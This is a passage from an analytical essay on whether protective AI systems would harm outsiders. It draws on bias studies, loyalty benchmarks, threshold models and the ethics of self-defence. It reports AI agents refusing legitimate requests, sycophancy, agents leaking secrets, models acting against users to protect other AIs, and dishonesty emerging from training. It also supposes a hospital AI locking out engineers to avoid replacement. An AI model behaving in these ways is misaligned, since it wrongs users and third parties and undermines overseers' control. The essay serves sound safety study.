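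Lei, Wang and colleagues obtained a similar result in *Truth or Tribe* (2026) without naming any groups. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B detailed personalities, then had each model hear from one participant with a similar personality and one with a different one. All three accepted wrong answers more often from the similar participant, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 largely ignored correct answers from the dissimilar one. Hiding the personality descriptions nearly eliminated the preference. In a separate test, instructing GPT-4o to judge each argument only on its logic also reduced the preference significantly.

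Nobody in these experiments gained or lost anything from the answers, so the models had no chance to show care. Their bias could still hurt people. If a hospital's AI ignores a correct drug warning because it came from another company's system, a patient may die even though nobody intended harm.

### Do models favour other AIs?

If models count other AIs as insiders, all humans could become outsiders. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito et al., 2025) reported that language models favour text written by language models over text written by people. But a model may prefer such text because the style is clearer or more familiar, not because an AI wrote it. To show that models favour AI authors, researchers would have to keep the text the same and change only whether it is attributed to an AI or a person.

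Soffer and colleagues ran a similar test with answers. Models adopted a wrong answer 17.4% of the time when it was attributed to other AI assistants, 11.8% when it was attributed to humans and 13.3% when the participants had no stated identity. The last two rates were not significantly different. The models therefore gave extra weight to answers attributed to AIs without significantly discounting those attributed to people. The researchers suggest that training models to defer to humans may protect human opinions from the usual penalty for outsiders, or that the models treated the unlabelled participants as human anyway.

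*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models it tested sometimes acted against their users' wishes to protect another AI, which is more worrying than preferring another AI's writing. But GPT-4o mini stopped favouring its own group when Wang's team described the other group as human. These experiments give some evidence that models favour other AIs, but none of them shows that models regard people as enemies.

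### Siding with the user

Most people use a language model alone. If it sides with them, the people they talk about may lose out. Cheng and colleagues studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions* (2025). They found that models often endorsed users who described wronging someone, and that this made users less willing to repair the conflict.

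Suppose Ben reads his girlfriend's private messages and asks a chatbot whether he was wrong. If it assures him he had good reason to worry, he is less likely to apologise. Part of the harm from the chatbot's kind reply then falls on his girlfriend, who is the outsider here.

This could be partial care, like the sympathy that led students to move Sheri Summers up a waiting list. But if the chatbot cared about Ben, it would consider what the quarrel might do to him, and sometimes tell him to apologise. Training to please users explains this pattern better. A model trained only to please will reassure Ben today and his girlfriend tomorrow, if she describes the same quarrel from her side, because it sides with whoever is typing rather than looking after one particular person over time.

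### Loyalty as the goal

Sometimes people want a model to take sides. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, studied AI agents that deal with someone else on a person's behalf. This person, whom they call the principal, is the agent's ward in the sense used here. In one of their examples, a woman wants $15,000 for her used car but would accept $12,000, and she asks the agent to keep the lower price secret. When the buyer asks for her lowest price, a disloyal agent tells him.

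Li and Shi's test, PrincipalBench, counts this as harm to the principal, along with giving in to pressure, hinting that she is desperate to sell, and putting her secrets into an advertisement. It also counts refusing her reasonable requests. Without that rule, an agent could get a perfect score by refusing every request.

They ran 13 models through 36 scenarios, each with three sets of instructions, and repeated the tests five times. Nine models harmed the principal in less than 20% of tests. GLM-4.6 did so in 46%, GPT-5 mini in 54%, GPT-5 in 71% and Qwen3.5-27B in 75%. The last three did so mostly by refusing too much. They leaked secrets in only 3% of tests but wrongly refused requests in 67%. The nine least harmful models leaked secrets in 12% and wrongly refused requests in 14%.

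So a model can protect the principal's secrets by becoming more cautious, but it then tends to refuse things she wants done. Li and Shi tried to overcome this trade-off by improving the instructions, training small models to copy a larger one, and using reinforcement learning. In one small model, the first round of copying reduced both leaks and wrongful refusals, though these reductions could have been due to chance. Later rounds often reduced one but increased the other, and none of the versions they compared had low rates of both. They conclude that the limit comes from the problem itself rather than from their methods. This seems premature, because they retrained models with only 8 billion parameters and used a small set of scenarios. Li's company, Pine AI, sells agents that dispute bills for customers, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

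The agent was instructed to treat the other party as a stranger whose credentials and urgency are only negotiating tactics, and it sometimes mistook the principal herself for the stranger. It refused her requests in nine of 12 tests designed to provoke this mistake, but in only three after the researchers added a label showing who would read each message. An agent that is suspicious of outsiders therefore also needs a reliable way to recognise its ward.

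Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, found similar failures in a much larger set of tests. While negotiating a rental, for example, GPT-5.5 revealed its user's budget. They trained small models to keep such secrets, using the reward

R = U − 0.5L

where U is how well a reply advances the user's goal and L is the share of damaging information that the other side can work out from it. Both run from 0 to 1, so a reply that fully achieves the goal but gives away 40% of the damaging information earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Training reduced leaks by 31 to 44 percentage points in the models with 8 billion parameters. One of the team's models, with only 4 billion, also did better on PrincipalBench than one of the 8-billion-parameter models that Li and Shi had trained, so there is clearly room for improvement in small models.

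This reward gives no weight to the landlord's welfare, even though the researchers say elsewhere that truthfulness, law and safety limit what an agent may do for its user. PrincipalBench is similar, although a few of its scenarios protect other people's secrets, such as the names of witnesses to an incident, and its instructions forbid the agent to make things up. In both cases, the researchers designed the loyalty to be selective. That may be reasonable when the landlord can look after himself, but neither benchmark measures what happens to him.

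Li and Shi also describe how Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 partly on business skills and on resisting adversarial agents, and found that this had contributed to dishonest behaviour. Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating. This is only one company's experience with two models, but it suggests that making an agent better at defending its ward could make it less trustworthy to everyone else.

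Sycophancy and disloyalty may have a common cause. Li and Shi think agents give away secrets because training taught them to help whoever is speaking. The same habit would make a chatbot side with Ben when he describes a quarrel, and with the buyer when he asks for the seller's lowest price. An agent that cared about the woman selling her car would protect her interests even while talking to the buyer, unless it didn't realise that revealing her lowest price would hurt her.

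### How to test for care

None of these experiments raises a model's concern for one individual and then measures how it treats that individual's rival. Chen's costly choices and scripted histories offer a starting point. Suppose that a model works for Maya, who is looking for a flat, and Tom is looking for one in the same building. Researchers would increase the model's concern for Maya, then give it two separate decisions about the welfare of both:

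| Decision | Spare Tom | Harm Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that helps Maya | Maya 4, Tom 4 | Maya 5, Tom 0 |
| Harm that helps nobody | Maya 4, Tom 4 | Maya 4, Tom 0 |

Say the model starts with a weight of 1 for Maya and 0.4 for Tom. In the first decision, sparing Tom is worth 4 + 1.6 = 5.6 and harming him is worth 5, so the model spares him. If its weight for Maya doubles, the values become 9.6 and 10, and it harms him. Like the voter who came to support a policy that hurt outsiders, the model has become more dangerous without becoming hostile. In the second decision, harming Tom does Maya no good, so a model would prefer it only if Tom's weight were negative. If greater concern for Maya made models harm Tom more often in this decision, that would be evidence that caring itself leads to hostility.

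It would be hard to increase the model's concern without also hinting that it should take sides. Researchers could give one set of copies an account of Maya's troubles, a second set an unemotional order to put her interests first, and a third set a neutral text of the same length. If the first two sets treated Tom equally badly, obedience would be enough to explain the result. Researchers could also train a model to look after people in situations where nobody else was affected, and introduce a rival only in the final test.

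Other changes would test the remaining explanations. Maya could ask for something that would clearly hurt her, such as help signing a ruinous lease, to see whether the model tries to please her or protect her. Researchers could test for imitation by showing the model other assistants that neglect their clients. If it then neglected Maya too, it was probably copying the others all along. The researchers would have to repeat everything in many wordings, including some that never describe Maya and Tom as rivals, because deleting one sentence changed the results of Chen's free task.

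## Whom would a protective system treat as a threat?

In the proposed test with Maya and Tom, the model knows how each choice will affect both of them, but outside the laboratory a protector usually has to guess. A man waiting at a school gate may be a kidnapper or a pupil's uncle. The protector's response depends on how dangerous it thinks he is and how much it would mind being wrong.

### How much suspicion is enough

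Suppose a stranger is hostile with probability p. If he is hostile and nobody stops him, the ward loses L units of welfare. Stopping him costs him H units, whether or not he was hostile. The protector gives the ward's welfare a weight of wᵢₙ and the stranger's a weight of wₒᵤₜ. It acts when

p × wᵢₙ × L > wₒᵤₜ × H

Dividing both sides by wᵢₙ × L gives the probability above which it acts:

p* = (wₒᵤₜ / wᵢₙ) × (H / L)

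If stopping the stranger would hurt him as much as he might hurt the ward, H equals L. A protector that weights the two equally then has a threshold of 100% and never acts on suspicion alone. If it gives the ward ten times the stranger's weight, the threshold falls to 10%, and at a hundred times it falls to 1%. If the stranger's weight is zero, any suspicion is enough for it to act. If his weight is negative, the threshold is negative too, and the protector attacks even people it knows to be harmless.

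Now suppose that 10 of 1,000 strangers are hostile. A warning sign, such as loitering, appears in 90% of the hostile strangers (9 of 10) and 10% of the harmless ones (99 of 990). Only about 8% of the strangers who show the sign (9 of 108) are hostile, because hostile strangers are so rare. Among strangers who don't show it, about 0.1% (1 of 892) are hostile.

| Ward's weight to stranger's | Threshold | Strangers attacked | Harmless people among them | Hostile strangers missed |
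|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 10:1 | 10% | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 100:1 | 1% | 108 | 99 | 1 |
| 1:0 | 0% | 1,000 | 990 | 0 |

If L and H are both 1 unit, the attacks at 100:1 prevent 9 units of harm to the wards and do 108 units of harm to strangers. Someone who counted everyone equally would call this a disaster. The protector gives the wards 100 times the weight, so it counts 900 units of benefit against 108 of harm and has no reason to change its behaviour. Yet it doesn't dislike strangers, and would spare any it knew to be harmless.

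A protector can also be wrong about p. At 10:1, a protector that overestimated the danger by a quarter would put a flagged stranger's probability of being hostile at 10.4% instead of 8.3%, and would attack all 108. If caring for someone also makes a protector warier, as it may make parents, the two effects add up.

### The smoke-detector principle

The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses nearly the same formula to explain why the body's defences so often respond when there is no threat. An animal that hears a noise should run if the probability of a lion is greater than the harm from running divided by the harm from being caught. If running uses 100 calories and an attack would do harm equivalent to losing 10,000, the animal should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. When the chance is just above 1%, there is no lion in about 99 of every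 100 escapes. In *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, Nesse assumes that being caught is 1,000 times as harmful to an impala as running, so at the threshold it runs from 999 harmless noises for each real predator. He writes in *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry* that he couldn't believe his own calculations at first.

The impala pays for its own false alarms, whereas a protector's false alarms fall mainly on strangers, and the protector discounts their losses. If attacking also costs the protector C, in the same weighted units, the threshold becomes

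p* = (wₒᵤₜ × H + C) / (wᵢₙ × L)

A mother mouse may be injured in a fight, and this risk (C) gives her a reason to hold back even if she gives the intruder's welfare no weight. An AI that freezes a stranger's bank account or reports him to the police risks very little. If it also gives his welfare little weight, there is not much to keep its threshold for attacking high. This inference from the formula suggests that an AI could be more willing to attack than an equally partial animal.

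Making a protector less sensitive can also cause harm. Nesse warns that suppressing a patient's cough after surgery can lead to pneumonia. Similarly, the protector at 10:1 in the example harms no innocent people but lets all ten hostile strangers through.

Nesse points out that better evidence can reduce false alarms without making anyone less safe. Suppose the warning sign appeared in only 9 harmless strangers instead of 99. Half of those flagged would then be hostile, and the protector at 100:1 would attack 18 people instead of 108. The protector at 10:1, which attacked nobody before, would now be confident enough to attack the same 18, including 9 harmless people. Better evidence can therefore make a moderately partial protector more dangerous to innocent people, even though it makes a very partial one less dangerous.

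### Striking first

People will attack a stranger just because he could harm them, even if he has no reason to. Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) showed this in *Preemptive strike* with a game in which two players each have 1,500 yen and a button. If neither presses, both keep all their money, which is the best outcome for both. The first to press pays 100 yen, while the other loses 1,000 and can no longer strike back.

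Almost half of the players pressed the button. When only one of the two players could press it, one person out of 26 did. Someone who enjoyed hurting others would have pressed in both versions, so most of the attackers were probably afraid. In a second experiment, the researchers divided people into groups on trivial grounds. Players attacked outsiders 32% of the time and insiders 29%, which was not a significant difference.

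Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017), in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, repeated the game with 176 students and lower stakes. This time 19.3% attacked, and the rate was the same against insiders and outsiders. Those who attacked had worried more that the other player would attack first. Only five of the 176 said they would be happier with a successful attack than with peace.

A frightened player can be right to press in this game, but only because other players are frightened too. Suppose both players are equally fast and care only about money. In the 2013 version, pressing costs a player 100 yen if the other doesn't press, and an average of 550 yen if the other does, because each has an even chance of being too slow. Not pressing costs 1,000 yen if the other presses and nothing if the other doesn't. Pressing is therefore cheaper on average when the chance that the other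 player will press is above 18%. Almost half of the players pressed, so pressing was the better choice. With the lower stakes of 2017, the threshold was 33%. Only 19% pressed, so those who did would have lost less on average by not pressing.

These players were protecting their own money. *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016) studied something closer to protecting others by letting groups of three decide together. Each person had 500 yen, and an attack cost each attacker 100 yen and each victim 400. When single players faced each other, about 40% attacked. Groups of three facing one person attacked about twice as often. The researchers had expected people to be more aggressive when they faced a group.

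One of their explanations is that the group had more to lose, 1,200 yen in total against the single player's 400. This fits the threshold, because when a group faces one person, L and C triple but H does not, so the threshold falls if the players care at all about their victim. When two groups face each other, all three triple and the threshold stays the same, and those groups did attack about as often as single players. But this explanation came after the results, and each condition had only 50 decisions. The groups may instead have wrongly expected a lone opponent to panic and strike first.

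*What Makes People Go to War?* (Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk, 2016) more directly studied the wish to protect one's group, by varying whether people saw their own side as the attacker or the defender. This wish led people to retaliate and to strike first against a group that might become dangerous. When the researchers removed the threat, the groups stopped fighting.

The prospect of gain has much less effect. Mifune (2022), in *Null results for the steal-framing effect on out-group aggression*, used a two-pool game like De Dreu's. In the first of two experiments, 73 students put an average of 148 yen into the pool that only helped their own group and 55 yen into the pool that also hurt outsiders. Telling some of them that the second pool moved outsiders' money to their own group made no significant difference.

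People attack mainly in defence, but an attack counts as defensive because of the attacker's motive, whether or not the victim was dangerous. Some writers on oxytocin have treated defensive aggression as the more benign kind, yet almost everyone who lost money to an attack in the strike game had either meant no harm or pressed the button out of fear too. A protective AI that attacked only when it believed its wards were in danger could likewise harm strangers who meant no harm or were themselves acting out of fear.

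### A town of frightened agents

Language models can also act out a conflict when told they are under threat. Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, built a virtual town of 25 characters run by a Mistral model and split them into two arbitrary groups. Over three simulated days, the characters planned, moved around and talked to each other. The researchers repeatedly added statements to each character's perceptions and memory about whether it felt that the other group threatened its own group's safety and resources. They added separate statements about whether it felt a threat to its group's values and traditions.

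Across 40 runs, both kinds of threat made characters more hostile. One character, for example, shouted over the others in a discussion and explained his plan to dismantle Group B. The threat to safety and resources had about twice the effect of the threat to values, and once it was present, adding the threat to values made almost no difference. Characters who had had peaceful contact with the other group were less hostile in the following hour. But the researchers had not assigned anyone to have this contact, so it may not have been the cause.

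Abdurahman and colleagues also found a pattern of activity inside the model that corresponded to hostility. When they strengthened it, the average hostility of the model's responses to new situations rose from 1.6 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Strengthening the patterns for threat also increased hostility, but much less. This suggests that the model's internal representation of a threat can affect how it responds.

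The researchers told the characters how they felt, so the characters never had to decide whether anyone was dangerous. The simulation therefore shows what a model may do once it accepts that there is a threat, but not how much evidence it would need first. The characters also had no one to look after. The model may simply have been writing what a frightened person in a story would do.

In preliminary tests, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 suppressed the hostility or refused to produce it, so the researchers chose a model with looser restrictions. Safety training can evidently prevent open hostility, but it may be less effective against subtler harms, such as an assistant deleting a stranger's message because it predicts the message will upset its user.

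### Likely targets

Researchers don't yet seem to have tested which people a caring AI would treat as a threat. The threshold suggests several candidates, but existing observations support these inferences only indirectly.

An AI that cares for one user learns about other people mostly from that user. Suppose Nadia tells her assistant that her estranged sister is cruel and unstable. The assistant has no other information about the sister, so its estimate of p is high before she has done anything. It might hide the sister's messages from Nadia, including one saying that their father is ill. Researchers have observed chatbots siding with users who described wronging someone, but giving a flattering answer is very different from acting against the other person.

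*Social drives 1* gives another reason to worry about how a protective AI would treat relatives. Byrnes says we tend to see someone as an enemy if he spends time with a suffering friend of ours, stays relaxed and leaves without doing much to help. We don't react this way to someone who never knew about the suffering. An AI that copied this instinct might therefore judge the sister who visited Nadia and went home more harshly than one who never came. If it began to treat her as an enemy, it would give her welfare negative weight and could act against her without suspecting her of anything. Byrnes also notes that people can manipulate someone who cares about them by pretending to be upset, so a user could deliberately turn a protective AI against a rival.

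A protector may be certain what a critic or rival will do. Suppose a critic is sure to publish a harsh review of a user's novel, so p is 1. The review will reduce the user's welfare by 2 units, and getting the critic sacked would reduce the critic's by 50. A protector that weights the user's welfare over the critic's at 10:1 counts the user's loss as 20 and leaves the critic alone. At 100:1, it counts the loss as 200 and tries to get the critic sacked. The same reasoning would apply to another applicant for a job the user wants, so a protector that treats every loss to its ward as a threat would have a reason to defend the ward against ordinary competition.

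A national AI would most obviously treat other countries as threats. The possible losses are so large that even a remote danger could seem to justify an attack. Suppose disabling a foreign radar station would do 1 unit of harm to foreigners and might prevent an attack that would do 1,000 units of harm to the nation. The probability needed to justify disabling it is 0.1% for an impartial protector and 0.01% for one that weights harm to its own nation 10:1 over harm to foreigners. If the other country would retaliate with probability q and do R units of harm to the wards, this threshold rises by q × R / L, where L is the harm from the feared attack. With a 10% chance of retaliation as damaging as the feared attack, the threshold rises by 10 percentage points, so the risk of retaliation restrains this protector far more than concern for foreigners does. That restraint disappears if the protector's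 strike destroys the other side's ability to respond, as pressing the button did in the strike game.

In *War or Peace?*, Jing, Gries and colleagues (2017) used the same game to study attacks on people from rival great powers. The players included students from the United States and China. The researchers concluded that people's readiness to attack depends on how they see the two powers' dependence on each other. These results come from individuals playing for money and may not apply to governments or their AI systems.

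Other AI systems might be easier targets. A protector that thinks another AI has no welfare sees no direct harm in disabling it, so H is zero and the slightest suspicion is enough for the protector to act. The harm would fall on people who relied on the disabled system, such as hospital patients. Two protectors could also make each other more dangerous. If each knows that the other will act on a 1% suspicion, each has good reason to expect an attack and to attack first. However, the models in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* sometimes protected other AIs, so hostility between AIs is far from certain.

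Making everyone a ward doesn't solve the problem, because wards can endanger each other. Suppose an AI gives all humans the same weight and suspects that a biologist may release a virus that would kill a million people. Killing him would take one life, so H/L is one in a million, and so is the threshold. The AI would kill him, or anyone else who seemed equally dangerous, on almost no evidence, even though it is impartial. In the strike game, too, belonging to the same group didn't make people significantly less likely to strike each other out of fear.

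A protective system may be most likely to treat people as a threat when they want to alter it or switch it off. Suppose an AI monitors 200 hospital patients, and engineers have announced that they will replace it with a newer system, so there is no doubt that they will try. If the AI estimates a 5% chance that the new system will miss a failing heart, it may see a serious danger to its patients. Locking the engineers out would seem to waste only an afternoon of their work. The AI could give the engineers' interests the same weight as the patients' and still lock them out, especially if it overestimated its own reliability. The closest evidence comes from the models that protected other AIs, but it doesn't show whether a model would resist replacement for the sake of the people in its care.

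## When may a protector harm an outsider?

The threshold in the last section predicts when a protector will attack, given how much weight the protector gives the stranger, but not whether the attack would be right. A mother who would do anything for her child may feel entitled to act on a 1% suspicion, but the stranger can fairly ask why her feelings should decide what happens to him. Philosophers have approached the question of when such an attack is right through the ethics of care, which starts from relationships, and through the ethics of self-defence and war, which starts from rights.

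### Care ethics and the stranger

Care ethics began in the 1980s with the psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher of education Nel Noddings. In *Caring*, Noddings (1984) complained that moral philosophy had concentrated on principles and neglected the experience of caring and being cared for. In a chapter that Aiken reprints in *Feminist Ethics*, she places each of us at the centre of several circles. The people we love are in the innermost circle, and people we know and respect are further out. Beyond them are people we have not met, some of whom are already linked to us, such as a daughter's future husband.

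In Noddings's theory, obligations to care weaken where no relation exists. She dismissed sending five dollars to starving children in Cambodia as a "poor second-cousin to caring". According to *Caring versus the Philosophers* (Slote, 1999), her theory places the question of how we should act toward distant strangers outside caring altogether. But Noddings thinks a caring person dreads a stranger who turns up at the door, because he is hard to turn away once he is there.

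Noddings contrasts fathers with mothers, saying a mother might sacrifice any principle to save her child, though she calls this contrast far too simple. The mother would not give up her child to save ten other people, and would look for some other way. But refusing to sacrifice a child is different from killing ten people to save him, and Noddings thinks anyone who has to use violence is already "diminished ethically".

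In *Caring*, Noddings imagines a carer tempted to sacrifice a sick man to save several others. As the carer reaches for him, she senses his fear and trust and cannot do it. Noddings (1999) quotes this passage in *Two Concepts of Caring* but refuses to turn it into a principle or to condemn people who choose differently. The carer holds back because she is face to face with the man, and she might feel no such reluctance if she could kill him by signing a form.

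Card (1990), in *Caring and Evil*, objected that Noddings's ethic cannot adequately explain how strangers should treat one another. This is a serious gap, because we can easily harm people we will never meet. A factory owner who pollutes a river may have no relation to the families downstream, but he still has a duty not to poison them. The political theorist Joan Tronto warned in *Moral Boundaries* (1993) that care tends to become parochial, since carers readily put the needs of those close to them above greater needs elsewhere. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* also discusses this charge.

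In 1999 Noddings conceded that she had paid too little attention to "caring about" people we can't look after in person, which may be the foundation of justice. She also described care as pathological in people who care only for their own. But she still ranked looking after someone in person above concern at a distance.

The philosopher Virginia Held went further and argued that care is not enough without justice. As Aiken summarises her view, care can exist without justice, as in some unjust families, but nobody would start thinking about justice without some concern for others. Suppose loving parents spend all their savings on their son's education and nothing on their daughter's. Loving both children more would not necessarily make them divide the money fairly. Held's view, like Bloom's case against empathy, implies that a carer needs more than warm feelings to work out what she owes other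 people.

Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, mainly worries that people who leave too much to AI will lose their own capacity to care, but also argues that caring is morally neutral in itself. Drug cartels care about their operations just as Médecins Sans Frontières cares about its own. For Rousse, ethical care must also respect accountability, autonomy, reciprocity and non-domination, so that carers remain answerable to the claims of others. These conditions explain what is wrong with a cartel's devotion to its business, but they are too general to settle whether a parent may injure a stranger to save her child.

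### Favouring a ward and harming an outsider

Suppose a boy and a girl are drowning, and the boy's father has one lifebelt. He throws it to his son, and the girl drowns. Now suppose the girl is already wearing the lifebelt, and he pulls it off her to give to his son. In both cases the boy lives and the girl dies, so the weighted sum from the start of the report gives them the same score. Most people would forgive the father in the first case and condemn him in the second, where he has killed the girl.

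Philosophers call the duty to help a positive duty and the duty not to harm a negative one, and most think the negative duty is harder to override. A parent may favour her own child when giving help, but she is not therefore free to hurt someone else's child. The negative duty can still be overridden, and almost everyone would agree that a father may break a stranger's window to reach a lifebelt for his drowning child.

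Favouring someone can also wrong outsiders without injuring them. The students who moved Sheri Summers up the waiting list did nothing directly to the other children, but they gave her a place that others had a better claim to. A parent may spend her own money on her own child, but a nurse who gives her son another patient's medicine takes something from that patient.

### An innocent threat

Harming someone to defend another person usually has to meet three conditions. The target must be liable to the harm, meaning that it would not violate the target's rights, and the harm must be necessary and proportionate to the good it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) includes a case that makes these conditions hard to apply. In a version with a child, a terrorist has rigged Marta's phone so that her next call will detonate a bomb beside a six-year-old boy, Leo.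 Marta doesn't know this and is about to ring her dentist. Leo's mother, Irene, has found out and is watching from across a valley with a rifle.

If Irene can stop Marta by shouting, shooting her is unnecessary and therefore wrong. Necessity also depends on the chance of success. Killing an attacker may count as necessary if it has a 90% chance of saving the victim and breaking his arm has a 10% chance, but it may not if breaking his arm has a 70% chance. Harm to someone who has forfeited his rights counts for less. A man fleeing a murderer may push the murderer off a ledge, breaking the murderer's leg, even if he could escape by jumping and breaking only his own arm. Marta has done nothing wrong, so Irene would presumably have to accept a broken arm rather than break Marta's leg.

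Proportionality rules out using a flamethrower to kill someone who is about to slap you, even if nothing else would stop the slap. The limit is much stricter when the person harmed is innocent. A victim may be entitled to kill several murderers to save himself, but killing one innocent person as the lesser evil usually requires saving considerably more lives, as in the trolley dilemma.

Killing Marta would save only one life, so a great deal depends on whether she is liable. Philosophers disagree about what makes a person liable:

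| What makes someone liable | A jealous man attempting murder | A careful driver who loses control of her car | Marta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being to blame for the threat | Liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Being morally responsible for it, even without blame | Liable | Liable | Not liable |
| Being about to violate someone's right, even without acting | Liable | Liable | Liable |

The philosopher Jeff McMahan defends the second account. He thinks the driver is responsible because she knows that driving is risky, whereas someone in Marta's position has no reason to think that a phone call could hurt anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this seems to be a difference of degree, since it is possible that somebody has rigged the phone. Judith Jarvis Thomson's account, in the last row, makes it easier to justify saving Leo, but it implies that people can violate rights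 through no choice of their own. Critics say that a falling stone could then violate someone's rights too.

A protector may also mistake an innocent outsider for a threat. In another of McMahan's cases, a man's car breaks down and he knocks at a house to ask for help. The owner mistakes him for his identical twin, an escaped murderer, and takes aim. Her mistake is reasonable, but the visitor has done nothing to lose his rights. On McMahan's account, she becomes liable to defensive force, so a protector's honest fear does not remove an innocent outsider's right to defend himself. Her liability seems harsh if the twin was a notorious child-killer and she believed she had to protect her own child.

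### Lazar's meteors

If Marta isn't liable, Irene needs another justification for killing her. Lazar (2013) argues in *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War* that a close relationship can sometimes provide one. He begins with war, where he thinks armies inevitably kill people who are not liable. In a 1944 survey, 568 American infantrymen said that, after the wish to finish the job, mainly loyalty to their group and thoughts of home and loved ones kept them fighting. Lazar admits that this partiality could be the sort of chauvinism that morality should condemn, and asks whether any of it is defensible.

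Associative duties are duties we owe to particular people because we have a valuable relationship with them. Lazar thinks such relationships strengthen ordinary duties in two ways. A father should take greater risks to save his drowning son than to save a stranger. More controversially, his duty to his son can also outweigh more harm to other people. Lazar argues for this with three cases, in which a woman has a missile that can deflect a meteor:

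1. A meteor will kill five people. If she deflects it, it will kill one bystander instead. She should deflect it.
2. One meteor will kill five strangers and another will kill her daughter. She can deflect only one, and it will land harmlessly. She should save her daughter.
3. A single meteor will kill her daughter. If she deflects it, it will kill a bystander.

If saving the five matters more than not killing the bystander, and saving her daughter matters more than saving the five, then saving her daughter matters more than not killing the bystander. So Lazar concludes that she should deflect the meteor in the third case too. He illustrates this with numbers, which he says are arbitrary:

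| What she must avoid | Weight of the victims' interests | Weight of her own part in the deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing the bystander | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Letting five strangers die | 500 | 550 | 1,050 |
| Letting her daughter die | 200 | 900 | 1,100 |

The daughter's interests count only twice as much as a stranger's. Most of the difference comes from the wrong a mother does by abandoning her child. On these numbers, she could not justify killing two bystanders, which would weigh 2,000. Lazar defends killing only one person to save one, and only as a side effect that the mother foresees but doesn't intend. He doesn't think she may aim the meteor at a bystander if hitting someone were the only way to stop it from exploding and killing her daughter, because she would be using the bystander.

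Many philosophers think that the woman is permitted, but not required, to deflect the first meteor. That weakens the argument, because permissions don't always combine in this way. In Frances Kamm's example, a woman could save a drowning child only at great risk to herself. She may miss an appointment to save him, and she may play golf rather than take the risk, but she may not miss the appointment to play golf. Lazar replies that the danger, not the golf, excuses her from the rescue, so the excuse has no bearing on whether she may miss the appointment to play.

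Lazar himself raises a harder case. A woman may kill two people to save ten, and may save herself rather than the ten, but surely may not kill two to save herself. Lazar concedes that he can't fully repair the version of his argument that relies on permissions. He thinks saving a daughter differs from saving oneself because the mother owes her daughter protection. That is plausible, but anyone who doubts that such a duty can justify killing will also doubt his conclusion about the third meteor.

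McMahan (2013), in *Comment on “Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War”*, raises the stronger objection that even if the argument works, it covers only redirecting an existing threat. Suppose the woman could stop the meteor only by detonating a bomb that would kill the bystander. McMahan thinks this would be wrong even to save five people, and so also to save her daughter. Philippa Foot similarly compared diverting a trolley with saving five hospital patients by releasing a gas that kills a sixth. Soldiers nearly always create new threats, and usually mean to kill the people they shoot.

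In *A Reply to McMahan*, Lazar answers that some killings are more wrong than others, and that intention is only one of several things that matter. He thinks killing soldiers who are not liable is among the less wrongful kinds, partly because soldiers are less vulnerable than civilians and have in some sense accepted the risk. This argument may work for war, but it does little to justify Irene shooting Marta. Marta is defenceless and has accepted no such risk, and Irene would have to shoot her deliberately.

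### Partial and impartial answers

Other partialists would let Irene shoot. The philosopher Jonathan Quong argues that we may give extra weight to our own lives and the lives of people close to us, even when this means killing someone who is not liable. It is hard to tell a mother that she must watch her son die because the woman about to kill him is blameless. McMahan himself accepts that a parent might be permitted to kill a bystander as a side effect of saving her child, but not of saving a neighbour.

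Impartialists can reply that Marta may have a mother too. Michael Otsuka argues that someone who poses a threat through no fault of her own has the same moral status as a bystander. On this view, if Irene may not kill a bystander to save Leo, she may not kill Marta either. Partialists also have to explain why the extra weight doesn't allow a starving man to eat a baby. They have proposed further principles to rule this out, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that their views still conflict with common intuitions in many cases.

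If the permission depends on a relationship, it may not extend to a bodyguard who has never met Leo. Philosophers disagree about whether Irene could pass it on to the bodyguard. A strong urge to protect someone doesn't create the permission either. Lazar bases it on the value of the relationship, including shared history, mutual understanding and sacrifice. The men in De Dreu's experiments who protected group members they had met that day had almost no such relationship with them, however protective they felt.

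### Conditions both sides accept

McMahan and Lazar would both reject much of the harm described in earlier sections. A rival for a cash prize or a critic who writes a harsh review doesn't violate the ward's rights, and the loss to the ward is far too small to justify seriously injuring an innocent person. Even when the danger is serious, the protector must choose a less harmful defence if one is likely to work, and must not inflict harm out of proportion to the threat. Both also think it is especially hard to justify using an innocent person as a tool, for example by holding her up as a shield.

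Whether a protector may harm an outsider also depends on the ward's own conduct. If Leo grew up to be a gunman and the police had to shoot him to stop a massacre, Irene's love would not entitle her to kill the officers. McMahan and Lazar agree that the duty to protect someone has little force when that person is liable to the harm.

McMahan's partialist and impartialist colleagues can also agree that Marta may defend herself if she sees Irene take aim. Quong would let Marta give her own life the same extra weight that Irene gives Leo's. On McMahan's account, Marta still has her right not to be killed, and Irene is responsible for threatening it. Even a justified killing would not cancel that right. Lazar holds that a duty keeps its force when a stronger one overrides it, so a mother who rightly deflects a meteor onto a bystander has still wronged him. Many philosophers think she would owe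 his family compensation.

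## How could a caring AI be kept from harming outsiders?

Philosophers' conditions on defending others protect people only if designers can build an AI that follows them. Designers could leave out the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering, or extend the AI's care to more beings. They could also forbid harm instead of having the AI weigh it against benefits, or write concern for third parties into the principles a model learns from. These remedies address different parts of the problem, so designers could combine them.

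### Leaving out the hostile drives

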